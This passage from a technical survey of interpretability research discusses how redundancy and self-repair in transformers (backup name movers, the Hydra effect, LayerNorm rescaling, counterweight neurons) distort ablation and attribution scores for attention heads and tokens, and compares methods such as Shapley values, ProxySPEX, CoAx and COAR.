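Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained a transformer with ten layers of eight heads and no MLPs to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. Any two neighbouring numbers reveal the step, so a sequence of 40 or more numbers is extremely redundant. The model saw no damaged sequences in training, yet it was still right 94.9% of the time when they replaced 10% of the numbers, never including the last, with 0. Scoring the numbers one at a time would probably give most of them scores near zero, even though they are the model's only evidence.

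Accuracy fell to 67.0% with 30% of the numbers replaced and to 22.6% with 50%. Spoofing may account for part of this decline, because a 0 in the middle of a sequence is false information.

Garg and Beck also disabled heads while the input was damaged, by making them attend equally to every position up to the current one. They did this in one layer at a time and averaged the accuracy over the ten layers:

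| Numbers replaced | All heads intact | 4 of 8 heads disabled | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.949 | 0.950 | 0.939 | 0.953 |
| 30% | 0.670 | 0.683 | 0.653 | 0.650 |
| 50% | 0.226 | 0.189 | 0.200 | 0.225 |

Disabling every head in a layer made almost no difference. The average probably doesn't hide an indispensable layer, because if accuracy had dropped to zero for one layer in ten, the top row would show about 0.85. Garg and Beck conclude that recovery doesn't depend on the heads of any single layer. Several layers together may still be essential, and a head with uniform attention still passes on an average of the value vectors. The experiment therefore can't show whether a layer's heads are idle, have duplicates in other layers, or do work that later layers compensate for when it is lost.

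They ran a similar test on five pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, deleting from 10% to 100% of the text in the question and, for reading tasks, the passage. They left the answer choices and the answer unchanged. At 50%, a science question about warming one's hands became "George wants to hands rubbing. skin will the?", followed by the original choices. Accuracy fell steadily as they deleted more, and questions about a passage were the most fragile. Deleting words or replacing them with words such as "the" and "of" reduced accuracy the most, while inserting irrelevant sentences reduced it the least.

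Garg and Beck also compared the damage's actual effect on the answer's logit with a linear estimate, the kind that gradient scores give. The estimate's error was up to about eight times as large when the damage changed the model's answer as when the model recovered.

### Remedies and their cost

The most direct remedy is to remove the copies together, but we first have to find them. The 1,024 heads of an 8-billion-parameter Llama form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million groups of three, so in practice researchers can test only groups they already suspect, such as heads with the same function. Copies are easier to identify in prompts, where a text search can find many repeated statements.

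Shapley values don't require a list of heads suspected of being redundant. They also distinguish idle heads from duplicates, since an idle head gets 0 and each of *k* interchangeable heads gets 1/*k*. But the computation required grows exponentially with the number of items scored. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which applies Shapley values to retrieved documents, finds the computation feasible only for small numbers of documents. One step of its method also assumes that the documents are independent, which is unrealistic because documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

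Sampling makes larger problems feasible, but it matters which subsets we sample. Suppose any one of *k* copies is enough for the answer, and we fit a linear surrogate to random deletions that keep each source with probability one half. A copy then makes a difference only when all the others are missing, so without a LASSO penalty its score is

$$w = \frac{1}{2^{\,k-1}}$$

For two copies this is 1/2, the same as the Shapley value. For five copies it is 0.06, compared with a Shapley value of 0.2, and the LASSO penalty could easily push it to zero. So a surrogate like ContextCite's, which works well when evidence appears once or twice, should get worse as repetition increases. KernelSHAP, a standard way to estimate Shapley values, puts more weight on very small and very large subsets. With ten sources, the formula from Eggen and colleagues gives a subset containing one source 70 times the weight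 of a subset containing five. A copy is more likely to appear without the others in a small subset, and its effect is visible when it does.

Even an exact Shapley value can be ambiguous. If the output were max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), the model would need both heads, and removing either one would destroy the output. Shapley values and integrated gradients would again give each head 1/2, exactly as they do for duplicates. An interaction term distinguishes the two cases:

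$$I_{AB} = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{A only}) - f(\text{B only}) + f(\text{neither})$$

For the duplicates, this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. For heads that work only together, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, and for heads whose effects add up, it is 0.

Measuring every interaction among up to *d* of *n* units takes on the order of $n^d$ model runs. *SPEX* (2025) reduces this to roughly *s* × *d* × *n* runs by assuming that only a small number *s* of interactions matter. With 100 units and interactions among up to five of them, it still needs about 20,000 runs.

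*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) reached the same accuracy with about a tenth as many runs. The method records the model's output for random subsets of units, fits an ensemble of decision trees to the results, and calculates the interactions from the trees. This works because interactions tend to be nested, meaning that if three words interact strongly, pairs of them usually do too. The trees do less well when interactions aren't nested. On four datasets, the method predicted the effects of deletion about 15% to 25% better than a linear surrogate.

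Butler and colleagues also applied the method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing random subsets of heads from three layers at a time and measuring accuracy on history questions. Pruning by interactions preserved more accuracy than pruning by a linear surrogate or taking the best of 5,000 random subsets. This may be because, as in the two-head model, linear scores of 1/2 each give no reason to keep one head and drop the other, whereas an interaction of −1 shows that one is enough.

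Interactions, especially those between heads in the same layer, explained more of the variation in deeper layers. But these heads may not be duplicates, because their effects on accuracy can fail to add up even when they contribute independently to the model's margin. Each search also covered only three neighbouring layers, so it could not find duplicates outside them.

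## How later components offset a removed head

A backup head contributes more when other heads are missing, unlike a duplicate head, which does the same work whether or not its duplicate is present. The first examples of backup heads were the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, which began to copy "Mary" when Wang and colleagues mean-ablated the three name movers. The researchers warned that ablating part of a model changes the structure experimenters will find in it.

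Later components can offset the removal of a head, an effect known as self-repair. Researchers disagree about whether these components start doing something new after the ablation or only continue what they were already doing.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found a similar response when they ablated whole attention layers in their 32-layer Chinchilla model. To ablate a layer, they replaced its output with its output on each of 15 other prompts. They measured every layer's direct effect on the most likely token before and after. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 substantially increased the direct effect of attention layer 20 but hardly changed the direct effects of the other attention layers. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

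Late MLP layers also responded to ablations. Many of them lower the logit of the most likely token in the intact model, but they lowered it less when an ablation removed an attention layer that had been raising it.

At the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, the two together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating an attention layer that contributed 1.0 to the logit would therefore lower the logit by only about 0.3. The compensation was most regular at layer 23, where the size of the loss explained 92% of its variance. Almost all the compensation there came from the MLPs, but later attention layers contributed more when the ablated layer was earlier in the network.

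Self-repair doesn't require dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. Dropout was a suspected cause because it might train the network to compensate for missing parts, but the Chinchilla model shows self-repair and was trained without it.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show why a total effect can vanish for two different reasons:

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

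Let *u* be the input, *x* the output of the component under test, which normally equals *u*, and *f* what a later component adds, so that the final output is *y* = *x* + *f*. If the later component erases, then *f* = −*x* and *y* is always 0. If it repairs, then *f* is 0 when *x* = *u* and *u* otherwise. Setting *x* to 0 leaves *y* unchanged in both cases, so both get the same ablation score. But an erasing component cancels *x* even without an ablation and has less to cancel after one, while a repairing component adds nothing until *x* is missing.

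### Measuring the repair of a single head

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text. They define it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with an unrelated one, so the head's direct effect falls to about zero, a change of −0.5. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit had fallen by 0.7 instead, the self-repair would be −0.2, meaning the ablation also made later components perform worse.

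Rushing and Nanda applied this measure to several families of models, using up to a million tokens. A head usually has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so for each head they averaged over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. Later components partly offset the loss of many late heads, but ablating those heads still lowered the correct logit on average.

The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. Head 20.14 in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects, but their size showed no clear relation to how much ablation changed the logit. So we can't correct ablation scores by assuming that later components restore a fixed share of the loss, such as 70%.

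### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed some repair. This model runs its attention heads and MLP in parallel within each layer, so only the final normalisation, LayerNorm, comes after these heads and can offset their removal. LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a factor *S* proportional to the stream's length.

Let *r* be the final residual stream and *L* the direction of the correct token's logit, so that the logit is (*r* · *L*)/*S*. Ablating the head changes *r* by ΔH and the scaling factor from *S* to *S′*. The new logit is

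$$\frac{r \cdot L + \Delta H \cdot L}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\,\bigl(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}\bigr)$$

where the change in direct effect uses the original scale *S*. Subtracting the original logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose the correct logit is 12, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ablation shortens the stream so that *S*/*S′* is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 12 = +0.24 and the second is 1.02 × −0.5 = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.27 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets almost half of the drop.

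The stream usually gets shorter because the outputs of different components tend to point in similar directions, especially when they support the same token. For head 11.2 in Pythia-160M, *S*/*S′* was above 1 on 91% of its top tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token.

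Rescaling doesn't restore any information, because it multiplies all the logits by the same factor. It increases a lead of 10 logits to 10.2, for example, but it can't move a token that has fallen behind back into the lead.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm compensates for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They sometimes describe this as 30% of the repair, but they calculate it as a percentage of the direct effect. The figure also depends on their decision to use only the top 2% of tokens and limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100, which they made because dividing by a direct effect near zero gives enormous values. They therefore treat the 30% as a sign that rescaling matters, not as a precise measurement.

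### Neurons with less to erase

Part of the remaining repair comes from MLP neurons that normally cancel part of the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. If we ablate the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The measured repair is 0.7, although no component has taken over the head's function.

A few neurons can account for much of this. In more than 40% of the cases that Rushing and Nanda examined in Llama-7B, a single one of the final MLP's 11,008 neurons offset at least 10% of the direct effect of head 30.8. Different neurons do this on different text. When they ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that offset the most on more than 16% of the tokens examined. These few neurons are only part of the mechanism, since roughly 40% of the neurons in the layer also changed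 a little, with many of the changes cancelling out.

Components often oppose each other even in models that haven't been ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the directions of what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated directions. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

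In these families, a layer partly undoes what the previous layer added, even during a normal run. Removing the previous layer also removes the need for that correction, which could look like self-repair. But the pattern is absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup name movers there.

Rushing and Nanda suggest another explanation for backup heads, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an early component signals that a task, such as copying a name, needs doing. The first head that can do the task does it and signals that it is complete. If that head is missing, the early signal remains and triggers a later head to do the task.

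To test this, they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began to copy names. They also found a head in GPT-2 Medium whose direct effect shrank when they added its own output to its input, as we would expect if the output signals that the task is done. However, previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have backups, so the hypothesis probably doesn't apply to every kind of head.

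### Finding backups by removing heads twice

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, developed a method for finding backups. On their version of the name task, GPT-2 small had a logit difference of 2.57, and zeroing all three name movers lowered it by only 0.28. They measured how much each group of heads contributed directly to the difference before and after the removal:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
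|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 known backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

The backups nearly tripled their contribution, but they supplied only about half of the compensation. The rest came from the other heads, whose combined contribution changed from negative to positive. This group includes the negative name movers, which probably suppressed "Mary" less when the name movers were removed.

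The method, called CoAx, ablates each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of heads. Write *z* for the intact model's logits and $z_M$ for the logits after removing a set *M*. With *R* as the chosen set, the two effects of candidate *u* are

$$\delta_u = z - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta_{u|R} = z_R - z_{R \cup \{u\}}$$

and its score is the growth in the size of its effect:

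$$\text{score}_u(R) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|R}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$$

The function $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the change in logits across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. Changes to the logits of very unlikely tokens therefore have little effect on it, and adding the same amount to every logit has no effect. A head that is equally important in both conditions scores zero.

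When one head is removed, the change in the candidate's effect is the interaction term described for redundant heads, with its sign reversed. When several are removed, the change is the sum of every interaction between the candidate and the removed heads. CoAx calculates this sum from two ablations per candidate, without measuring each interaction.

### Why intact scores can miss a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are invisible to common scores from the intact model. Let *q* be 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are removed. A backup has activation *b*, normally 1, and the output logits are

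$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \bigl[q + (1-q)\,b\bigr]\,w$$

where *w* is the contribution that either the main heads or the backup can supply. In the intact model, *q* = 1, so the bracket equals 1 whatever *b* is. Zeroing the backup changes nothing, and the slope of the output with respect to *b*, which is (1 − *q*)*w*, is also zero.

A useless head with an activation of 1 never affects the output. Its activation, slope and ablation effect match the backup's, so any score calculated from only these three quantities must rank the two heads equally. After we remove the main heads, *q* = 0 and the bracket equals *b*. Zeroing the backup now removes *w*, but zeroing the useless head still has no effect. CoAx therefore gives the backup a positive score and the useless head a score of zero.

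The backup's activation is 1 throughout this example, so it could be a duplicate that always does the same work. CoAx gives both kinds of head a positive score and can't distinguish them. The proof also doesn't cover other information from the intact model, such as what a head attends to. In GPT-2 small, the known backups on average put 19% of their attention on the correct name, compared with 3% for other heads.

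### How well the method works

Gong and colleagues set aside the three name movers, ranked the remaining 141 heads, and used AUC to measure how well each ranking separated the eight known backups from the rest. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Score | When measured | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of zeroing the head | Intact | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | Intact | 0.650 |
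| AtP\* (layer-blocking step) | Intact | 0.665 |
| Effect of zeroing the head | After removal | 0.758 |
| AtP\* (layer-blocking step) | Difference between the two | 0.938 |
| CoAx | Difference between the two | 0.941 |

The improvement comes mostly from comparing the two conditions, since a gradient estimate does almost as well as CoAx when it makes the same comparison. The improvement also depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues found 16 other sets of three heads that matched the name movers in depth and in the damage they caused when removed. With these sets, the average AUC was only about 0.40.

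Although the AUC was 0.941, only four of the top eight heads on the list were known backups. Other measures from the intact model also worked well, with an AUC of 0.96 for attention to the correct name and 0.93 for the correlation between a head's activity and that of the name movers.

The known backups are a somewhat favourable test for CoAx, because Wang and colleagues identified them by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list without removing any heads. They looked for heads that attend to names and copy them but contribute little in the intact model. They found five, three of which were known backups. CoAx scored 0.983 on this list, while zeroing heads in the intact model scored 0.444.

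Rescaling alone also doesn't explain the backups' growth. When Gong and colleagues held the LayerNorm scale fixed, the backups kept about 80% of their growth, and the AUC rose to 0.983.

To test whether the backups' response matters, they removed the name movers and held the backups at their normal outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Holding the eight heads that CoAx ranked highest lowered it by 0.90, and holding the eight that AtP\* ranked highest in the intact model lowered it by 1.36, although none of the AtP\* heads was a known backup. Heads other than the known backups must therefore contribute to the repair, as the division of the compensation also suggests.

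The evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. Across 12 tests in GPT-2 small, the average rank correlation between CoAx scores and measured repair was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues then tested eight other models on repeated sequences. They removed each model's four main induction heads plus ten others, and compared the damage with that from ten random heads. Removing the heads chosen by CoAx did more damage than removing random ones in all eight models, averaging 6.7 times as much. Heads chosen by AtP\* in the intact model averaged 6.9 times as much, so CoAx's large advantage on the name task didn't carry over.

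CoAx also needs the user to supply the set of heads to remove, so it can look for the backups of a known circuit but can't find the circuit and its backups together.

### Every ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that an ablation changes the strength of a signal, and later components respond in proportion. On this account, the line that describes this response is already fixed in the intact model, so self-repair doesn't require anything to switch on.

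They gave four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters statements to judge as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. Let *a*(*x*) be a core neuron's activation on a statement and *a*(*x′*) its activation on the partner. With *m* as the midpoint of the two and Δ = *a*(*x′*) − *a*(*x*), they set the activation to

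$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

The dose λ is 1 in a normal run. At 0, the neuron has the same value for both statements, so it no longer distinguishes true from false. At −1, it has the partner statement's value.

At each dose, they measured what a later unit *r* contributes to the right verdict. They replaced the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, with the core at the matching dose, and recorded how far the preference for the right verdict fell. They fit the results with a line:

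$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is what the unit contributes when the core's signal is absent, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly the unit responds to that signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a *counterweight* and one with a positive slope a *relay*.

One neuron in layer 27 of the Qwen model is a counterweight, with a constant of about −1.79 and a slope of about −1.16. By the fitted line, it contributes −2.95 in a normal run, −1.79 without the core's signal and −0.63 when that signal is reversed. It opposes the right verdict in all three cases, but removing the signal makes its contribution 1.16 less negative, which an experimenter could mistake for repair.

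Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units, most of them single neurons, and 68 had slopes that differed reliably from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio may not hold for other units, because the team had chosen ones that raise or lower the logits of words such as "true" and "wrong".

To check the shape of the response, they fitted each line to three doses and used it to predict the results at two doses in between. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Adding a quadratic term improved the predictions, so the response is smooth but only roughly linear. Beyond a dose of −1, it usually levels off.

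The slopes also seem to reflect the trained network and not just the experiment. Units whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. However, alignment correlated about as strongly with the units' contributions in a normal run, so the relationship isn't specific to the slope.

### What dose an ordinary ablation gives

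Any replacement value *v* for a core neuron corresponds to a dose:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Replacing it with the mean, 2, gives a dose of 0 on both. Zero ablation gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, well past the partner's activation, and +2 on the false statement, which makes the signal for "false" stronger than normal. Zeroing the neuron therefore hurts the right verdict on the true statement and helps it on the false one.

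With resample ablation, the dose depends on the prompt that supplies the replacement. If that prompt is another true or false statement, the dose is usually near +1 or −1, so a single draw may change almost nothing or reverse the signal. Mean ablation can also give extreme doses when a neuron's activations on the two statements are close, and Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1. Some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda observed may therefore come from the ablations rather than from the components that respond to them.

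This formula is exact only for units whose activation is a single number. A head's output is a vector, and the zero vector may not lie on the line between the head's outputs on two prompts. Zeroing a head can therefore remove information that the two outputs share, whereas any dose on that line would preserve it.

### The same heads under both accounts

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the name task in GPT-2 small, using two of the three name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, as the core. The two names are swapped in the partner prompts. Ten heads that earlier studies had linked to the task are in later layers, where the core can influence them. Seven of these heads followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

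The steepest slope was −0.886, for the negative name mover 10.7, and the next was −0.127. The other negative name mover, 11.10, had a curved response, but adding 10.7 to the core made it linear. The remaining two heads, the backup name movers 10.1 and 10.6, had slopes indistinguishable from zero. The number of heads that passed depends on the reference convention, and all ten passed under the one used for the four larger models.

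The two accounts disagree about what backup heads do before an ablation. Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant heads that start to matter when the name movers fail. Ahmad and colleagues describe them as already responding to the name movers, with an ablation only revealing that response. As the name movers' signal is removed, a dormant head should do little until enough of it is gone, while the output of a head that is already responding should change steadily from the start.

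Gong and colleagues provide useful evidence on this point, because they also removed the name movers' output in steps:

| Name movers' output removed | Size of backups' output, relative to normal | Average loss from ablating one backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 1.038 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 1.077 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 1.114 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 1.150 | 0.104 |

Both measures rise in almost equal steps, with no sign of a threshold, and the backups have some effect even in the intact model. Both results fit the dose account better than the idea that a head switches on. But the figures are averages, as are the points to which Ahmad and colleagues fit their lines. If a head switched on at a different level for each prompt, its average response could also look like a line.

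Head 10.6 is harder for the dose account to explain. Gong and colleagues cite it as their example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers. Yet Ahmad and colleagues found almost no response in the same head. The two teams changed different numbers of name movers, and one measured direct effects while the other measured total effects.

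The studies also differ in whether the name movers still pass a name to later heads, which could matter more. When Ahmad and colleagues reverse the signal, the name movers write "John" instead of "Mary", whereas when Gong and colleagues zero the name movers, they write no name at all. A head that responds to a missing name, as the iterative inference hypothesis suggests, would react to the zeroing but perhaps not to the reversal. Neither study tests this explanation.

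Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out units that respond only after an ablation. Their evidence also comes from one true-or-false task and ten heads in one small model.

The accounts are compatible in other respects, partly because they are suited to finding different components. CoAx identifies heads whose ablation effect grows after the removal. A counterweight that opposes the answer less after the removal has a smaller ablation effect, so CoAx gives it a negative score even though it helps repair the output. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers probably repair the output mainly by opposing the answer less, while some backups may take over part of the copying.

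### Reading an ablation score

An ablation score measures a head's total effect, including any compensation by later components. When they compensate, the score is a poor measure of what the head was doing in the intact model. The three name movers contributed 2.52 of the logit difference, but removing them reduced it by only 0.28.

We can check a low score by repeating the ablation with the other heads held at their original outputs, as with redundant heads. We should also fix the later MLPs and the LayerNorm scale, because both can mask part of the ablation's effect. A head that writes to a position before the last affects the answer only through later heads, so the test must leave a path through one of them open, as path patching does.

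Removing several heads together helps only if the group includes the ones that compensate. Gong and colleagues compared the loss from removing each head separately with the loss from removing them together:

| Heads removed | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 known backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each group looks unimportant when it is removed alone, and the losses from removing its heads one at a time nearly sum to the loss from removing the whole group, so these tests give no sign of a backup. The dependence between the two groups shows up only when both are removed.

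Compensation distorts heads' scores more than their ranking. Rushing and Nanda argue that researchers can still use ablation to find circuits, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest and stay near the top even after partial compensation. The risk of misranking is greatest for heads near the cutoff and for tasks where compensation is almost complete.

Removing a head can also make the remaining heads' scores out of date. Ablating one backup hurts performance twice as much after the name movers are gone, so a pruning method that ranks heads only once, at the start, may delete the name movers and then their backups.

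## Which level better predicts the effect of a change

We can use either token scores or head scores to predict how a change will affect a model's output. Redundancy and self-repair make both kinds of prediction harder, though not necessarily to the same degree.

### A fair comparison

To find out which level predicts better, we need an experiment that treats tokens and heads alike in every other respect:

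1. Take one model, a set of prompts and the model's original response to each. Measure every effect as a change in the log-odds of that response.
2. Spend the same amount of computation on scoring tokens as on scoring heads.
3. Remove random sets of tokens and, separately, random sets of heads, using sets that played no part in the scoring. Predict each output by adding up the scores of the units that remain.
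4. Compare the predictions with the measured outputs, both by rank and by size.

The usual measure for size is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (f_k - \hat f_k)^2}{\sum_k (f_k - \bar f)^2}$$

where $f_k$ is the measured output after removal *k*, $\hat f_k$ is the prediction and $\bar f$ is the average output. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

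The hardest choice is how much to remove. Removing 10% of the heads might severely damage the model's output, while removing 10% of the tokens in a long prompt might barely change it. Adding up scores tends to predict small changes better, so using the same percentage would favor the level whose removals change the output less. We should test several sizes of removal at each level and compare those that change the output by similar amounts. We should also account for the number of units, because 1,000 runs test 50 sentences much more thoroughly than 1,024 heads.

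No published study seems to meet these conditions. Butler and colleagues come closest, because they applied ProxySPEX to both sentences and heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with similar budgets. Their largest budget for a prompt of 100 sentences works out at about 5,300 runs, and *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they used 5,000 for each group of 96 heads.

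But they measured different outputs for the two levels, using the perplexity of one response for sentences and accuracy on a set of history questions for heads. They also judged the sentence scores by $R^2$ and the head scores by how accurate the model remained after pruning. This would be nearly the experiment we need if it used the same output and the same test for both levels.

### Surrogate models at each level

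The next best evidence comes from separate studies that each fit a linear surrogate to random ablations at one level. ContextCite does this for sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted it with 32 to 256 random deletions per response, each removing about half the sentences. They report high linear datamodelling scores on three datasets, but their main results show the values only in a graph.

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, do the same for a model's internal components. Their method, COAR, sets the weights of a random few per cent of the components to zero and records the margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of any wrong one. After many ablations on the same example, it fits a linear formula that predicts the margin from one score per component. Shah and colleagues then ablate new random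 sets and calculate the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured margins.

In language models, the components are smaller than attention heads. Each is a single vector of weights from an attention or MLP layer, or a block of ten such vectors in the larger model. The table gives the average correlation for each share of components removed in the test.

| Model and task | Components | Ablations per example | 1% removed | 2.5% removed | 5% removed |
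|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, simple stories | 64,512 | 200,000 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions | 55,552 | 100,000 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| ResNet-50, images | 22,720 | 100,000 | – | – | 0.65 |

A simple sum of component scores can predict the effect of joint removals fairly well, even in a network with many interactions, but the scores have to come from joint removals. In the image model, scores from removing one component at a time reached a correlation of only 0.34. COAR, which uses joint removals, still did better when limited to 20,000 ablations, a fifth of its usual number. Single removal needs 22,720, so COAR's extra computation doesn't fully explain its advantage.

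### Why we can't rank the correlations

GPT-2's 0.89 is not directly comparable to a linear datamodelling score for sentences, because the first is a Pearson correlation with a margin and the second is a rank correlation with the probability of a response. The methods also used very different amounts of data. COAR used about three ablations per component in GPT-2, whereas ContextCite's example about Antarctica used 32 deletions for 98 sentences, or about one for every three sentences.

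The fraction of units removed probably matters most. Suppose two units are duplicates, so the output changes only when both are missing. That happens in a quarter of the tests if we remove each unit with probability one half, but in only about one test in 1,600 if we remove 2.5% of the units. A linear formula can't represent duplicates correctly, but removing only 2.5% of the units rarely exposes the error. Small removals are therefore an easier test, though large networks may contain many duplicates, so some errors will still show up.

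Surrogates also predict best when the test resembles the data they were fitted to. Shah and colleagues fitted one set of scores to the image model with 5% of components removed and another with 10% removed. The first set better predicted the effects of small removals, and the second those of large ones. Whether tokens or heads predict better could therefore depend on how much is removed.

More recent work on heads mostly tests whether a method finds the important ones. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization* fits a linear formula to random ablations across all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, using about 300 evaluations. Removing the five heads it ranked highest for school mathematics did about as much damage as removing the five that ProxySPEX found with 500 evaluations in three layers. The paper concludes that finding important heads doesn't require modelling interactions. That may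 be right, but finding five important heads is easier than predicting the effect of removing an arbitrary hundred. ProxySPEX also had only a tenth of its original budget in this comparison.

Scores at the same level can also differ widely in how well they predict a change's effect. In *Characterize Then Distill* (2026), gradient estimates for heads had a median rank correlation of 0.69 with the exact effects of patching those heads, across 1,959 predictions. The correlation was only 0.40 for a head's direct projection onto the answer, which was also about a quarter of the size of the true effect.

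*reward-lens* (2026) reports a worse result for reward models, which score how good a response is. In one such model, attribution scores for 64 attention and MLP blocks had an average rank correlation of −0.26 with patching effects. Late MLPs had the highest attribution but almost no patching effect. The test used only one pair of responses for each quality measured, and whole blocks instead of heads. Still, a poor choice of score could easily hide any advantage that one level has over the other.

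### Editing the prompt or editing the model

For most practical purposes, we can choose which level to score based on the planned change, scoring tokens to shorten a prompt and heads to prune a model. We can't use a score for the word "Mary" to predict what removing head 9.9 will do to other sentences, or a score for head 9.9 to choose which word to delete.

Component scores can allow a more general repair than input scores. Shah and colleagues trained an image classifier on data in which half the pictures of aeroplanes contained a small blue square. Adding the square to test pictures then lowered accuracy from 89% to 37%. For a single picture, a good input score would identify the square, and erasing it would correct the answer. Removing 25 filters chosen using component scores raised accuracy on all pictures with the square to 84% and changed accuracy on other pictures by no more than 1%.

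They chose the filters by taking the difference between each component's average score on target examples and its average on reference examples, then dividing that difference by its standard error. Ten pairs of pictures, each with one picture that had the square and one that didn't, were enough. They tested such edits only on image models, so we don't know whether similar edits to a language model would be as clean.

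### One input or many

A token score applies to one prompt, because the next prompt contains different tokens. The same heads process every prompt, so researchers can average a head's score over a dataset and use it on new inputs. Only a rule for computing token scores, such as the coefficients that AT2 learns, can carry over to new prompts.

Whether a head score carries over to other inputs depends on how similar the inputs are. Li and colleagues tested this in Pythia-410M with prompts made of repeated letters. One prompt might have 50 Bs and 150 Cs, and its partner the reverse. They measured how the change in counts shifted the model's preference between two answer words, then searched for small sets of heads responsible for the shift. Neither answer was correct, so the prompts tested only the model's response to the counts.

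The model then received sixteen short reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and had to say whether one state had more support than the other. Ablating eight heads chosen only on letter prompts with yes-or-no answers lowered accuracy by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for random sets of eight heads from the same layers. The chosen heads therefore matter for real sentences too, but they leave much of the model's ability unexplained.

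Transfer was much less reliable when the order of the letters changed. Li and colleagues chose eight heads for one ordering and patched them in another. They scored how closely this reproduced the full effect of the counts, with 1 for an exact match and 0 for no improvement over leaving the heads unpatched. The scores ranged from −0.84 to +0.89. Patching a set of heads that explains the effect when the Bs come first can therefore give a worse match than no patching when the Bs come last, even though the counts are the same.

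Arora and colleagues tried their learned rankings on other tasks with Llama-3.1-8B. Rankings transferred better between tasks whose scores were more strongly correlated. For example, heads 15.13 and 16.21 ranked high for subtraction, addition and calculations with months. This suggests scoring a few new inputs before reusing a dataset average, to see whether the ranking still correlates with the old one.

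### What finer units cost

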